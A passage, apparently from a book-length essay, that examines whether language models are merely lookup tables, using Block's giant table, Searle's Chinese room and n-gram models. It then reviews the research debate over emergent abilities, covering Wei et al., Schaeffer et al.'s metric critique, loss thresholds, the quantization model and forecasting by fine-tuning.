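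A machine typing at random could also produce a sensible conversation by luck. Shieber deals with this by sampling. Suppose we credit a machine with a general capacity only if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. If we test it on *k* conversations chosen at random, the probability that a machine below that threshold would do well in more than three-quarters of them is less than e^(−*k*/16). With 1,000 conversations, that is less than one in 10²⁷.

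His method requires the test conversations to be a random sample of the possible ones. Questions from a published examination are not such a sample, because they and their answers may be in the training data. A system that only retrieves stored answers can pass a very long test if its designers know the questions in advance. For a language model, whether the questions are new therefore matters more than how many there are.

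### What physics cannot settle

Block anticipated the objection about size and replied that his machine needs only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means. If someone defines a bachelor as an unmarried adult, one imaginary unmarried woman refutes the definition. Block adds that in a universe where matter is infinitely divisible, the table might fit inside a human head. In 2010 a user posting as "NedBlock" on the forum LessWrong granted that nobody could build the machine but added that "the point is a conceptual one". In a blog post on the same kind of machine, Pruss (2024) also says that we obviously couldn't build it and that this doesn't matter to the argument.

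Shieber concedes that Block is right in principle. He proposes that an agent is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, meaning that it hasn't memorised the replies. Block had discussed a similar amendment, which he credits to Daniel Dennett, and points out that anyone who adopts it has already conceded that the inner process matters. He adds that some variant of his machine might qualify if a system only has to postpone the exponential growth until the test is over. But requiring a system to avoid that growth altogether might exclude people, since nobody knows that our brains do.

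In his essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, argues that such growth matters, using the giant lookup table as one example. Complexity theorists distinguish tasks that need resources growing as a fixed power of their length, such as *n*², from tasks that need resources growing exponentially, such as 2ⁿ. For a length of 100, the first is 10,000 and the second is about 10³⁰. Both numbers are finite, so a philosopher who asks only what is possible in principle will treat them alike. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know how an actual machine works, because it rules out the explanation that requires exponential resources.

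Block can accept all of this. He wanted to refute a definition, and I think he succeeds. But a critic of AI who cites his machine is claiming that some existing system resembles it, and the size of the table is decisive for that claim. A program that could fit on a shelf of hard drives and talks sensibly for an hour to someone who raises unexpected topics is not Block's machine, because the machine's table would be far too large to fit there.

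This does not make the program intelligent by Block's standards. He imagines another device that computes the path of every particle in your body to work out what your fingers would type. It needs no exponential table because it solves the same equations repeatedly. Block suspects that it isn't intelligent either, since it is computing trajectories and not doing philosophy, but he admits that his case is incomplete. His argument about the table relies on the table's processing being extremely simple, and simulating every particle in a body is very complex.

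### Where the answers come from

In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky responds to the thought experiment by asking where the table came from. A table is extremely unlikely to contain a person's response to every situation by chance, so something must explain it. The obvious explanation is that somebody worked out the answers by consulting a person or running a simulation of one. In that case, intelligence did produce the replies, but earlier and somewhere else.

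This hardly conflicts with Block, who says that all the intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. The two disagree only about how much the table's origin matters. Block holds that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because it would still process information in the simplest possible way.

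Their agreement about origins helps separate Block's machine from a language model. Block insists that his argument doesn't apply to every machine people design, because a machine given general ways of learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, much as a child does. A language model's developers do not write its replies. If it recites a famous poem, the credit belongs to the poet, just as the credit for the pun belongs to the programmer. But nobody has worked out in advance how to explain a bug in a program written this morning, so that explanation can't be credited to someone else in the same way.

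McDermott goes further and argues that we cannot be sure even the table is unintelligent. He asks his opponents to grant that a computer program could accurately model Aunt Bertha's mind. Programmers often speed up software by doing some of its calculations beforehand, and McDermott applies this technique without limit. He replaces "read the judge's message and react to it" with a separate branch for each possible message, works out the reaction within each branch, and repeats the procedure for every later message. The result is Block's table, an immense list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, print that". Each step leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and McDermott sees no point at which the program would stop being intelligent.

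The argument has two weaknesses. First, small steps can add up to a large change. A man who keeps losing hairs eventually goes bald, even though nobody can say which lost hair made him bald. Second, to work out the reaction in each branch of McDermott's table, somebody has to carry out every calculation that the Bertha program would have made there. So if running that program involves thinking, all the thinking happens while the table is being built, and the finished table only replays the results. McDermott himself disqualifies a table filled in by a vast troupe of actors improvising Aunt Bertha's replies, because the judge would in effect be talking to the actors after a delay. It is hard to see why a table filled in by a simulated Aunt Bertha should be treated differently.

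He makes a better point about the tree of possible conversations. Any computer that runs for an hour can pass through only finitely many states, so one could draw its possible conversations as a tree like Block's. The same tree could describe a plain table or an extremely clever program, because it doesn't show how the machine gets from one branch to the next. The second step of the emergence reply is the same argument, applied to "it predicts tokens" instead of a complete record of behaviour.

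### Searle's room

John Searle's Chinese room resembles Block's machine but leads to a stronger conclusion. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself in a room with a set of English rules for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he returns answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, and he argues that a computer running the same program doesn't either. On this argument, scaling up changes nothing, because a thicker rulebook would give him more shapes to match without helping him understand what they mean.

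McDermott calls this kind of reasoning misplaced anthropomorphism. Someone who reasons this way picks out one part of a computer, imagines a person doing that part's job, and assumes that the whole machine understands only what the person would. Searle rejects the suggestion that the whole system understands, arguing that he could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Those who think the system understands can reply that the memorised rules might support an understanding that he cannot report in English.

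Size affects our intuitions here as well. Block describes a reply by the philosopher William Lycan to a similar example, in which an army of little people runs a robot. Lycan imagined shrinking to the size of a molecule inside somebody's brain. He would see only other molecules bouncing about, and it would seem absurd that they had anything to do with an experience. Our failure to find understanding among the parts is therefore weak evidence that the whole has none. Block grants that Lycan's picture changes how the example strikes us, but he thinks the effect disappears if one person does all the work, as in Searle's room.

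Block doesn't accept Searle's general conclusion. He thinks that some systems that only manipulate symbols are intelligent, depending on how their internal states affect one another. Searle's argument applies equally to a lookup table, a ten-line program and an exact simulation of a brain, so it cannot help distinguish "more of the same" from "different". It is also about understanding rather than performance, since Searle assumes that the room's answers are excellent, so it doesn't support a critic who says that a chatbot will never be able to do some task.

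### Between a table and a method

Real systems fall somewhere between Block's table and a general method. An *n-gram model*, the standard kind of language model before neural networks, is close to the table. It predicts the next token from only the last few, using a record of how often each token followed them in its training text. With 50,000 tokens, a table that looks two tokens back has 2.5 billion rows, and one that looks ten back would have about 10⁴⁷. Almost all the rows in the longer table would be empty, so the program has to fall back on shorter contexts. It can produce sentences that nobody has written, and in that slight sense it goes beyond its data. But it can't use anything outside its short window.

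McDermott's example of a forgotten name shows what more is needed. Early in a conversation, the judge gives his name and says he will ask about it later. A pure table needs a separate copy of the rest of the conversation for every possible name, while a program that can store the name and retrieve it needs only one. Block suggests that a few such tricks might shrink his machine enough to make it possible, perhaps with techniques like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1960s program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by responding to keywords. McDermott replies that nobody has shown how to do this with a short list of tricks. As more methods are added, the machine also becomes less like the trivial table that made the argument persuasive.

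The multiplication table makes the difference easier to measure. A table for numbers up to 100 has 10,000 entries, and one for numbers up to a million has a trillion. The method that children learn at school uses only the products of single digits, together with rules for carrying and adding, and it works for numbers of any length. It improves on the big table in three respects:

- *Compression*: it is much smaller than the list of answers it can produce.
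- *Generalisation*: it gives correct answers to sums that nobody has worked out before.
- *Reuse*: it applies the same few steps at every digit and in every sum.

The school method contains a small table, so finding some memorised content in a system does not show that the system is only a table. The test is whether the system can combine the stored pieces to handle new cases.

McDermott notes that a few kilobytes could record any position in his conversation tree, but that if the replies followed no pattern, a circuit for computing the next position would usually have to be astronomically large. A model can be small only because sensible replies are highly regular, and it can generalise to new questions only if it has captured some of those regularities.

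Grokking, the late jump in accuracy described earlier, shows that size does not separate a lookup table from a system that generalises. The network was close to a lookup table before the jump but not after it, though its number of parameters stayed the same. One model can also both memorise and generalise, so each of its abilities needs its own test. If a chatbot solves a well-known puzzle, a tester can change the numbers or reverse one of the conditions, so that a stored answer would be wrong, and ask again.

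Large collections of narrow rules are harder to classify. They are far smaller than a table of inputs and can answer many new questions, but each rule covers only a few situations. The "bag of heuristics" that researchers found in OthelloGPT, a network trained on board-game moves, seems to be of this type. Such a system partly passes the first two tests, so the third, reuse, is needed to judge how far it has moved from a table. Researchers can check for reuse by disabling one internal component and seeing which tasks suffer. If each component matters only to its own small group of cases, adding more components mostly increases the number of cases covered, as it does in Block's machine. If the same component is needed for many different tasks, the system has something like a method, and it may be possible to give the coarse-grained description of its workings that Krakauer and colleagues require.

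## Sudden gains with scale and the choice of metric

Defenders of AI who reach step 4 of the emergence reply claim that large models can do things that smaller ones cannot. Their evidence is mostly graphs of test scores against model size. On some tests, scores stay flat over a wide range of sizes and then climb steeply. Since 2023, researchers have argued about whether the steep climb comes from a change in the models or from the way the tests are scored.

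### The 2022 catalogue

The usual definition of an "emergent ability", one that smaller models lack and larger models have, comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). They add that extending the trend among the smaller models would not have predicted such an ability. According to *Emergence*, the paper received more than 5,500 citations in four years.

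"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", written mostly by Google researchers, mainly collected results that other teams had already published. The models came from several families, including OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Many of the tests used *few-shot prompting*, in which the tester puts a few solved examples in the prompt before a new problem, without changing the model. The tasks ranged from arithmetic and unscrambling words to answering questions in Persian. On each task, small models did no better than guessing, but past a certain size, models scored well above that level.

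| Ability | Model family | Parameters when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling word senses apart (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion |
| Adding eight-digit numbers with written working, after extra training | LaMDA | 40 million |
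| Solving word problems by reasoning step by step | LaMDA | 68 billion |

The last two rows list techniques. Wei and colleagues count a technique as emergent if it helps large models but has no effect on small ones or harms them. For example, training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and improved only much larger ones.

Wei and colleagues do not claim that an ability requires a model of a particular size. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain PaLM's results. Once researchers know that an ability is possible, they often find a way to give it to a smaller model.

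GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test at every size. Its developers suspected that the cause was the network's design or its training only to predict the next token, and they proposed trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM, which like GPT-3 reads in one direction and predicts the next token, later passed the test at 540 billion parameters. GPT-3's developers knew their system in detail and still misjudged the cause, so one model's failure is poor evidence that no model of its type can succeed.

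### Three-digit addition

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tests the model on adding two whole numbers chosen at random from 0 to 999. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Deep Ganguli et al., 2022) compares the results across model sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8 per cent, and the largest version, with 175 billion, got 80.2 per cent.

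These numbers rise dramatically on a graph, but most of the rise is between the last two models, which have 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained no model between those sizes, so the graph doesn't show whether the numbers jumped at 100 billion parameters or rose steadily between the two.

Ganguli and colleagues contrast these sudden gains with the training loss, which falls so regularly with scale that developers can forecast it. The loss can fall smoothly while performance on one task changes abruptly, because the loss averages over all the training text. Three-digit sums are a tiny part of that text, so a model could go from hopeless to excellent at them with almost no effect on the average.

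### How an all-or-nothing score makes a jump

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the scoring might be partly responsible. Exact-match accuracy counts an answer only if every part is right, and they warned that this could make steady improvement look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this warning into a mathematical argument and tested it. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

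Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long, and the model has the same chance *p* of getting each token right, independently of the others. Then the chance that it gets the whole answer right is *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

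A tester who looks only at the middle column sees almost no success at first, then a little, then a lot. In the first step, single-token accuracy rose by 30 percentage points, which raised the exact-match score by 11 points. In the last step, single-token accuracy rose by only 5 points, but this raised the exact-match score by 25.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scale by assuming that the loss on each token falls as a power of the model's size *N*, as the training loss does. In symbols, the loss is (*N*/*c*)^(−*a*), where *c* and *a* are positive constants. Since the loss is −log *p*, the chance of getting one token right is exp(−(*N*/*c*)^(−*a*)), and the chance of getting *L* tokens right is

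exp(−*L* (*N*/*c*)^(−*a*)).

This formula is smooth, but when model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis, the score stays near zero and then climbs. If *a* is 0.5, a model's score on ten-token answers equals the score that a model a hundred times smaller would get on one-token answers. Longer answers therefore shift the whole curve to the right without making it steeper, so a flat stretch that would otherwise lie among models too small for anyone to bother testing appears among the models people do test.

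Small tests make the flat part of the curve look flatter. A model that gets each token right half the time will get about one ten-token answer in 1,024 completely right. On a test with 100 questions, it has a 91 per cent chance of scoring zero, which would lead the tester to conclude that it lacks the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues add that testers often have too few large models to see how scores rise with scale.

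Multiple-choice tests create jumps in a different way, because the answers may be only one token long. The model gets a point if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. If it gives the right option 24 per cent and a wrong one 26, it scores nothing, and if a slightly larger model reverses those figures, it scores a full point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes the simplest case, in which a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of the model's size. The test result depends only on whether that score has passed a threshold, so it goes straight from 0 to 1. But a real test has many questions, and if some are easy and others hard, models will pass their thresholds at different sizes and the average will rise gradually. This mechanism therefore produces a jump in the average only when the questions are about equally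 difficult.

The same arithmetic can be applied roughly to GPT-3's sums. If each answer had three digits and the model got each one right independently, its exact-match scores would correspond to these accuracies:

| Parameters | Sums completely right | Accuracy per digit that would give this score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion | Under 1% | Under 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

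Guessing digits at random would give 10 per cent. The right-hand column still rises a long way, but no single step is tenfold. The table is only an illustration, because about half of the sums have four-digit answers and a model that fails to carry will get neighbouring digits wrong together. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that their assumption of independence is false, but defend it by saying that the resulting curves look like the published ones.

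### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, which anyone could query. They asked models of four sizes to multiply two-digit numbers and to add four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on long answers rose suddenly with model size. The researchers then rescored the same answers by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this measure, the models improved gradually with size. Using many more test questions, the researchers also found that even the smallest models were exactly right more often than chance would predict. As the formula implies, accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit in the answer.

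The second and third of these results are stronger evidence than the first. With only four model sizes, and a 26-fold gap between the largest two (6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters), drawing a gradual curve takes as much guessing about the untested sizes as drawing a sudden one. The small models' rare successes do not depend on what happens in that gap, and they show that the zeros on the earlier graphs came partly from testing the models on too few questions.

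For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published scores from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many researchers, which scores models by 39 preferred metrics. To find sudden gains, they divided each family's total gain by the typical gain between neighbouring sizes. Steady gains over nine steps give a ratio of about 9, while one large jump among tiny gains can give several hundred. Large ratios appeared under at most five of the 39 metrics. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the abilities that Wei had marked by hand as emergent.

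The 92 per cent would mean little if those two metrics also accounted for most of the tests. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench often scores one task by several metrics, so real jumps should have appeared under the others too. When they took tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, the jumps disappeared.

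"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also suggests that some sudden gains may be due to chance. BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, 40 metrics per task and 10 model families, which make about 88,000 combinations, though the paper gives the total as about a million. Anyone who searches that many graphs for a sharp rise will find some that are only noise.

In their third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately chose metrics that would create sudden gains in networks that process images, where researchers had not reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also improved steadily on single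 characters, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when they had to get several right in a row. These experiments show that a metric can produce the whole effect, but not that it did so in any particular language model.

The paper limits its claim to "some previously claimed emergent abilities" and says it does not rule out others in language models. Schaeffer was less careful in public. He told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He also said there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", but his experiments compared large models with small ones and did not examine how a model relates to its parts. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

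### Wei's reply

Jason Wei answered the critics the year after his paper appeared. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he argues that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would not help measure whether the model can add.

Wei's argument for caring about exact-match scores is convincing for sums, passwords and computer programs that must run. A shopkeeper who needs correct change, for example, can reasonably ignore how close a wrong answer was. The argument is less convincing for an essay or a translation, where an answer with one mistake is nearly as good as a perfect one. It doesn't conflict with the findings of Schaeffer and colleagues, because they explain why the exact-match curve bends as it does, not whether people should care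 about it.

Wei disagrees with them more directly about some of the data, saying that smoother metrics do not remove every jump. On a task that converts phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss on the correct answer also has a large kink that is hard to predict. On some BIG-Bench tasks, several metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size. Critics had also blamed the logarithmic scale used for model size on the horizontal axis. Wei redrew the arithmetic graph with a linear scale and still saw a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters, although the graph was harder to read.

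He also mentions tasks on which models get worse as they grow and then suddenly improve. Exact-match scoring cannot create this pattern by itself. Under Schaeffer's formula, the score rises whenever the accuracy per token rises, so a falling score means that the models became less accurate per token for a while. That decline needs an explanation that does not depend on the metric, although the later improvement in accuracy per token might still be gradual.

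Wei's other main example, step-by-step reasoning, is weaker evidence of a jump. Small models do worse with it than when they answer directly, and large models do much better. But a score that starts lower and rises faster with size will eventually overtake one that rises slowly, even if neither jumps. The example does show that people who tested the technique only on small models would have discarded it.

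Wei accepts that a model with 1,000,001 parameters would not be much better than one with a million. His point is that scores stay flat up to some size and then rise, so anyone who predicted the scores of larger models by extending the flat part would be wrong. Whether a smoother metric would have let them forecast the rise is a separate question.

### A threshold in the training loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that avoids several of these problems. The team, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, all with the same basic design and the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions and plotted the scores against training loss instead of model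 size.

Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a larger model trained for less if both had reached the same loss. In this experiment, size mattered only because it helped to lower the loss.

On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores gradually rose. Those four are two sets of mathematical word problems, one in English and one in Chinese, and two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. A loss of 2.2 means the model gives the right token a typical probability of exp(−2.2), or about 11 per cent. The 28 smaller models that the team trained on at most 500 billion tokens never got far below that loss, and they stayed close to guessing on all four sets.

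Du and colleagues then checked whether the scoring method had produced the flat stretch. On the two multiple-choice examinations, they replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can rise by arbitrarily small amounts. This probability also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached the same threshold.

The Brier score, on which lower is better, did improve before the threshold, and Du and colleagues' explanation matters for the earlier dispute. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option chosen at random will score 1.5 on average. If it learns to give every option 25 per cent, it will score (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75. This halves its score, but the model is no better at identifying the right answer. The Brier score can therefore improve smoothly because a model learns to spread its confidence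 evenly across the options. This may account for some of LaMDA's gains under the Brier score, although Du and colleagues did not use the same models or tests.

Du and colleagues' result supports Wei because the flat stretch on these examinations was real: it also appeared on a continuous measure. It supports Schaeffer because scores climbed gradually after the threshold instead of jumping. Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack. This definition keeps the threshold but does not require the model to be large.

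It has limits, most of which they acknowledge. The loss depends on the training text and on how the developers split it into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 in one team's experiment isn't comparable with 2.2 in another's. They tried continuous metrics on only two of the four flat sets, and not on the mathematical problems, where exact match is most likely to mislead. They also don't know why four such different sets share a threshold, though they suggest that these sets are harder than the other eight. The format doesn't explain the threshold, since RACE, a reading test, also uses multiple-choice questions with worked examples, and models improved on it from the start.

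### Are they only in-context learning?

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu and colleagues trace the supposedly emergent abilities to in-context learning (the skill that few-shot prompting relies on), together with memory and knowledge of language. Havlík rejects this view.

Their claim is about where an ability comes from, so it can be true or false however the argument over metrics is settled. A model that learns tasks from examples could improve at this suddenly or gradually. A tester can check for this learning separately by removing the examples from the prompt and seeing what the model can still do.

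If Lu and colleagues are right, there is less to explain, because one general skill might account for most of the more than one hundred listed emergent abilities. That is a useful correction, but it does not support dismissing the models as just statistics. Learning a new task from three examples is itself an ability, and nobody programmed it into the models by hand. It also depends on scale, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). The second half of step 4 would then rest on one ability with many uses instead of many separate abilities.

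According to the survey, the media also use "emergent abilities" more loosely, to mean in-context learning. Lu's conclusion is true by definition in that sense, and is informative only under Wei's definition, which doesn't mention how the model acquires the ability.

### What the metric finding changes

The work of Schaeffer and colleagues weakens the claim that abilities appear suddenly. A defender of AI who points to a steep exact-match curve has not shown that the models changed abruptly, unless a finer measure of the same answers also rises steeply. If the models had been getting more digits right all along, people were surprised partly because the score they were watching could not reflect that improvement.

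The choice of metric also changes what "absent in smaller models" means. GPT-3's small versions got a few long sums right, so the ability was rare in them rather than absent. Even a rare ability can be useful. A model that produces a correct ten-token answer once in 1,024 attempts is of little use to someone who asks once, but someone with an automatic checker could let it try 1,000 times and have a 62 per cent chance of at least one correct answer.

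Schaeffer and colleagues' finding does not contradict the claim that large models can do things that small ones cannot reliably do, because they only rescored the same answers. The largest GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time, while versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters failed more than 99% of the time. A critic who said in 2019 that a next-token predictor would never learn to add would have been wrong, whether the skill appeared suddenly or gradually.

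Steps 2 and 3 of the emergence reply do not involve scale, so they are also unaffected. The comparison with physical phase transitions loses its most visible support, because a jump caused by the scoring is not evidence that the network has reorganised. A smooth curve does not rule out reorganisation, though, since even a magnet with finitely many atoms changes direction along a steep but unbroken curve.

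### The dispute since 2025

Berti and colleagues conclude that continuous metrics smooth out some of the jumps but not all. Some of the remaining evidence for sudden gains comes from training the same kind of network several times from different random starting weights. The runs sometimes split into those that have the ability and those that lack it, with few in between. Schaeffer's point was that an all-or-nothing score can make gradual improvement look sudden. Averaging over many runs can have the opposite effect, because the average rises gradually as more of the runs succeed, even if each run improves suddenly.

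Averages can also hide changes within a test. The survey describes tasks of differing difficulty on which performance rises and falls with scale in opposite patterns, so the total looks stagnant. A flat line at the level of guessing might conceal progress on some questions and decline on others. This is a possible weakness in Du's experiment, which reported averages over whole examinations. The survey adds that the link between training loss and ability can break down completely when the test material is unlike the training text.

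*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, takes a similar middle position. It accepts that the choice of metric explains some reported cases, but lists sharp transitions that researchers have seen in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples, and in a network's internal representations during a single training run. A sharp change during one network's training is better evidence of a real transition than a jump on a graph of finished models, because researchers can measure the same network as often as they like and leave no 13-fold gaps between measurements.

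*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) supports Schaeffer's view and describes a result that would count against it. Researchers would score a benchmark both in the original way and with a continuous measure, fit a curve to the smaller models' results, calculate the model size at which the original score should rise sharply, and compare this with the size at which it did. A break in the continuous measure would be evidence of a real discontinuity. Du's result doesn't meet this strict standard, because the probability of the correct option began to rise at the threshold but didn't jump. Wei's phonetic spelling task might, but he had results for only a few model sizes, and a steep slope between distant points looks the same as a break.

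Berti and colleagues argue that both sides are wrong to focus on the shape of the curve, because an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. Like Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, they require a simpler description of what happens inside the network. For each ability, they would ask whether researchers can find a small internal mechanism that accompanies it, whether interfering with the mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether someone who knows the mechanism can ignore the individual weights. Researchers have begun to collect such evidence for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 that Wei listed have never been tested this way.

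## Whether new abilities can be predicted

The shape of a curve is also a poor guide to whether anyone could have predicted an ability. Whether a change was abrupt, whether anyone could have forecast it, and whether anyone did are separate questions. A solar eclipse begins abruptly, yet astronomers predict its time years ahead. House prices usually change gradually, and forecasters still get their direction wrong. Wei and colleagues' definition of an emergent ability requires both that the ability appear abruptly and that the trend among smaller models would not have predicted it. Under that definition, an ability could stop being emergent because someone invented a better forecasting method, even though the models had not changed.

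### Smooth averages over abrupt parts

Training loss falls smoothly as models grow, but particular abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose an explanation for both. They suppose that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call *quanta*. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and a well-trained model learns quanta in order of how often they help. They also suppose that this frequency follows a power law, with the *k*-th quantum helping on a share of tokens proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

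Suppose there are 100 skills, each taking up a billion parameters, and α is 1, so that skill *k* matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/*k*². A model with 10 billion parameters then has only the ten most common skills. Its error is the share of tokens that require a skill it lacks.

| Billions of parameters (and skills learned) | Tokens that call for a missing skill |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
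| 2 | 24% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 5.2% |
| 20 | 2.4% |
| 50 | 0.6% |

On a graph, the average error declines smoothly, roughly halving with each doubling of model size between 5 and 20 billion parameters. But on a test of skill 50 alone, every model below 50 billion parameters would score 0 and every model from there on would score 100 per cent. That jump lowers the average error only from 0.63 to 0.60 per cent, which is too small a change to notice.

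In general, when a model has learned *n* quanta, the shares of the quanta it has not learned have a sum roughly proportional to *n*^(−α). If each quantum takes the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to the model's size *N*, so the avoidable part of the loss falls as *N*^(−α). Researchers observe power laws of this kind.

A similar argument covers data. Suppose a model must see 1,000 examples of a quantum to learn that skill. If the quantum comes up once in a billion tokens, the model needs about a trillion tokens. So the theory would let someone who knew how often a skill comes up forecast when a model will abruptly learn it. Nobody has a list of these frequencies for a real language model. Michaud and colleagues made a start by automatically sorting a model's predictions into groups that seem to use the same skill. They tentatively report that the sizes of the groups roughly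 follow the power law the theory requires.

Michaud and colleagues tested whether a smooth fall in average loss can be made up of abrupt drops on separate skills. They used an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some of which came up far more often than others. Each input was a string of 0s and 1s, in which the first 500 digits showed which subtask to do and the last 100 were random. The answer was whether three particular digits, different for each subtask, had an odd or even sum. On each subtask the loss stayed flat and then dropped at a model size that depended on the subtask, while the average loss fell smoothly, following a power law. This shows that abrupt drops can add up to a smooth curve, but the researchers had built the separate skills into the problem.

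The results were less clear in real language models. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens in the Pythia models, an open family ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens draws on many quanta, as height depends on many genes. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve.

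Later work has found other problems with the quantization model. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), it usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls as training continues. If the *k*-th skill comes up with a frequency exactly proportional to 1/*k*, the model also implies that larger networks do no better than small ones, which is plainly false. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same idea to cases where developers run short of text. Rereading the same text does not supply new examples of rare skills, so the number of skills a language model can learn depends on the amount of distinct text as well as the model's size. Forecasts based on size alone would then overestimate the model's abilities.

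### Why forecasting looked hopeless in 2022

In a 2022 paper, Deep Ganguli and colleagues gave two examples of sudden gains besides three-digit addition. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where guessing scores 25 per cent, every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60 per cent. The share of working programs written by Google's models barely rose over a hundredfold increase in model size, then went from 6 to 13 per cent between 68 and 138 billion parameters.

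"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also attributes some surprises to the range of possible inputs. People can type anything into a language model, so some abilities stay unknown until somebody happens to ask for them, and extrapolating from earlier results doesn't help with an ability that nobody has thought to test. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found inputs that got it to discuss any subject.

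In his 2023 reply to the critics, Wei wrote that researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation, but could not predict other behaviours even from models trained with half its computation. He accepted that a smoother measure would be very valuable if it let people forecast exact-match scores, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one did.

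### Forecasting by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to predict new abilities a short way ahead. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, here on examples of a single task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a lower level of general ability than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning examples lower that level further. The team could therefore measure where weak models start to succeed with several thousand examples, with several hundred and so on, and extend the pattern to predict where models will succeed with the handful in an ordinary prompt.

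They describe a model's score by

score = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is the model's training loss. The score stays at the floor *B* until the loss falls below *E*, and then climbs in a straight line with slope *A*. The starting point *E* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples *D* through *E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^*a* + *C*. After fitting *k*, *a* and *C* to the fine-tuned models, the team set *D* to the number of examples in a normal prompt and read off the forecast.

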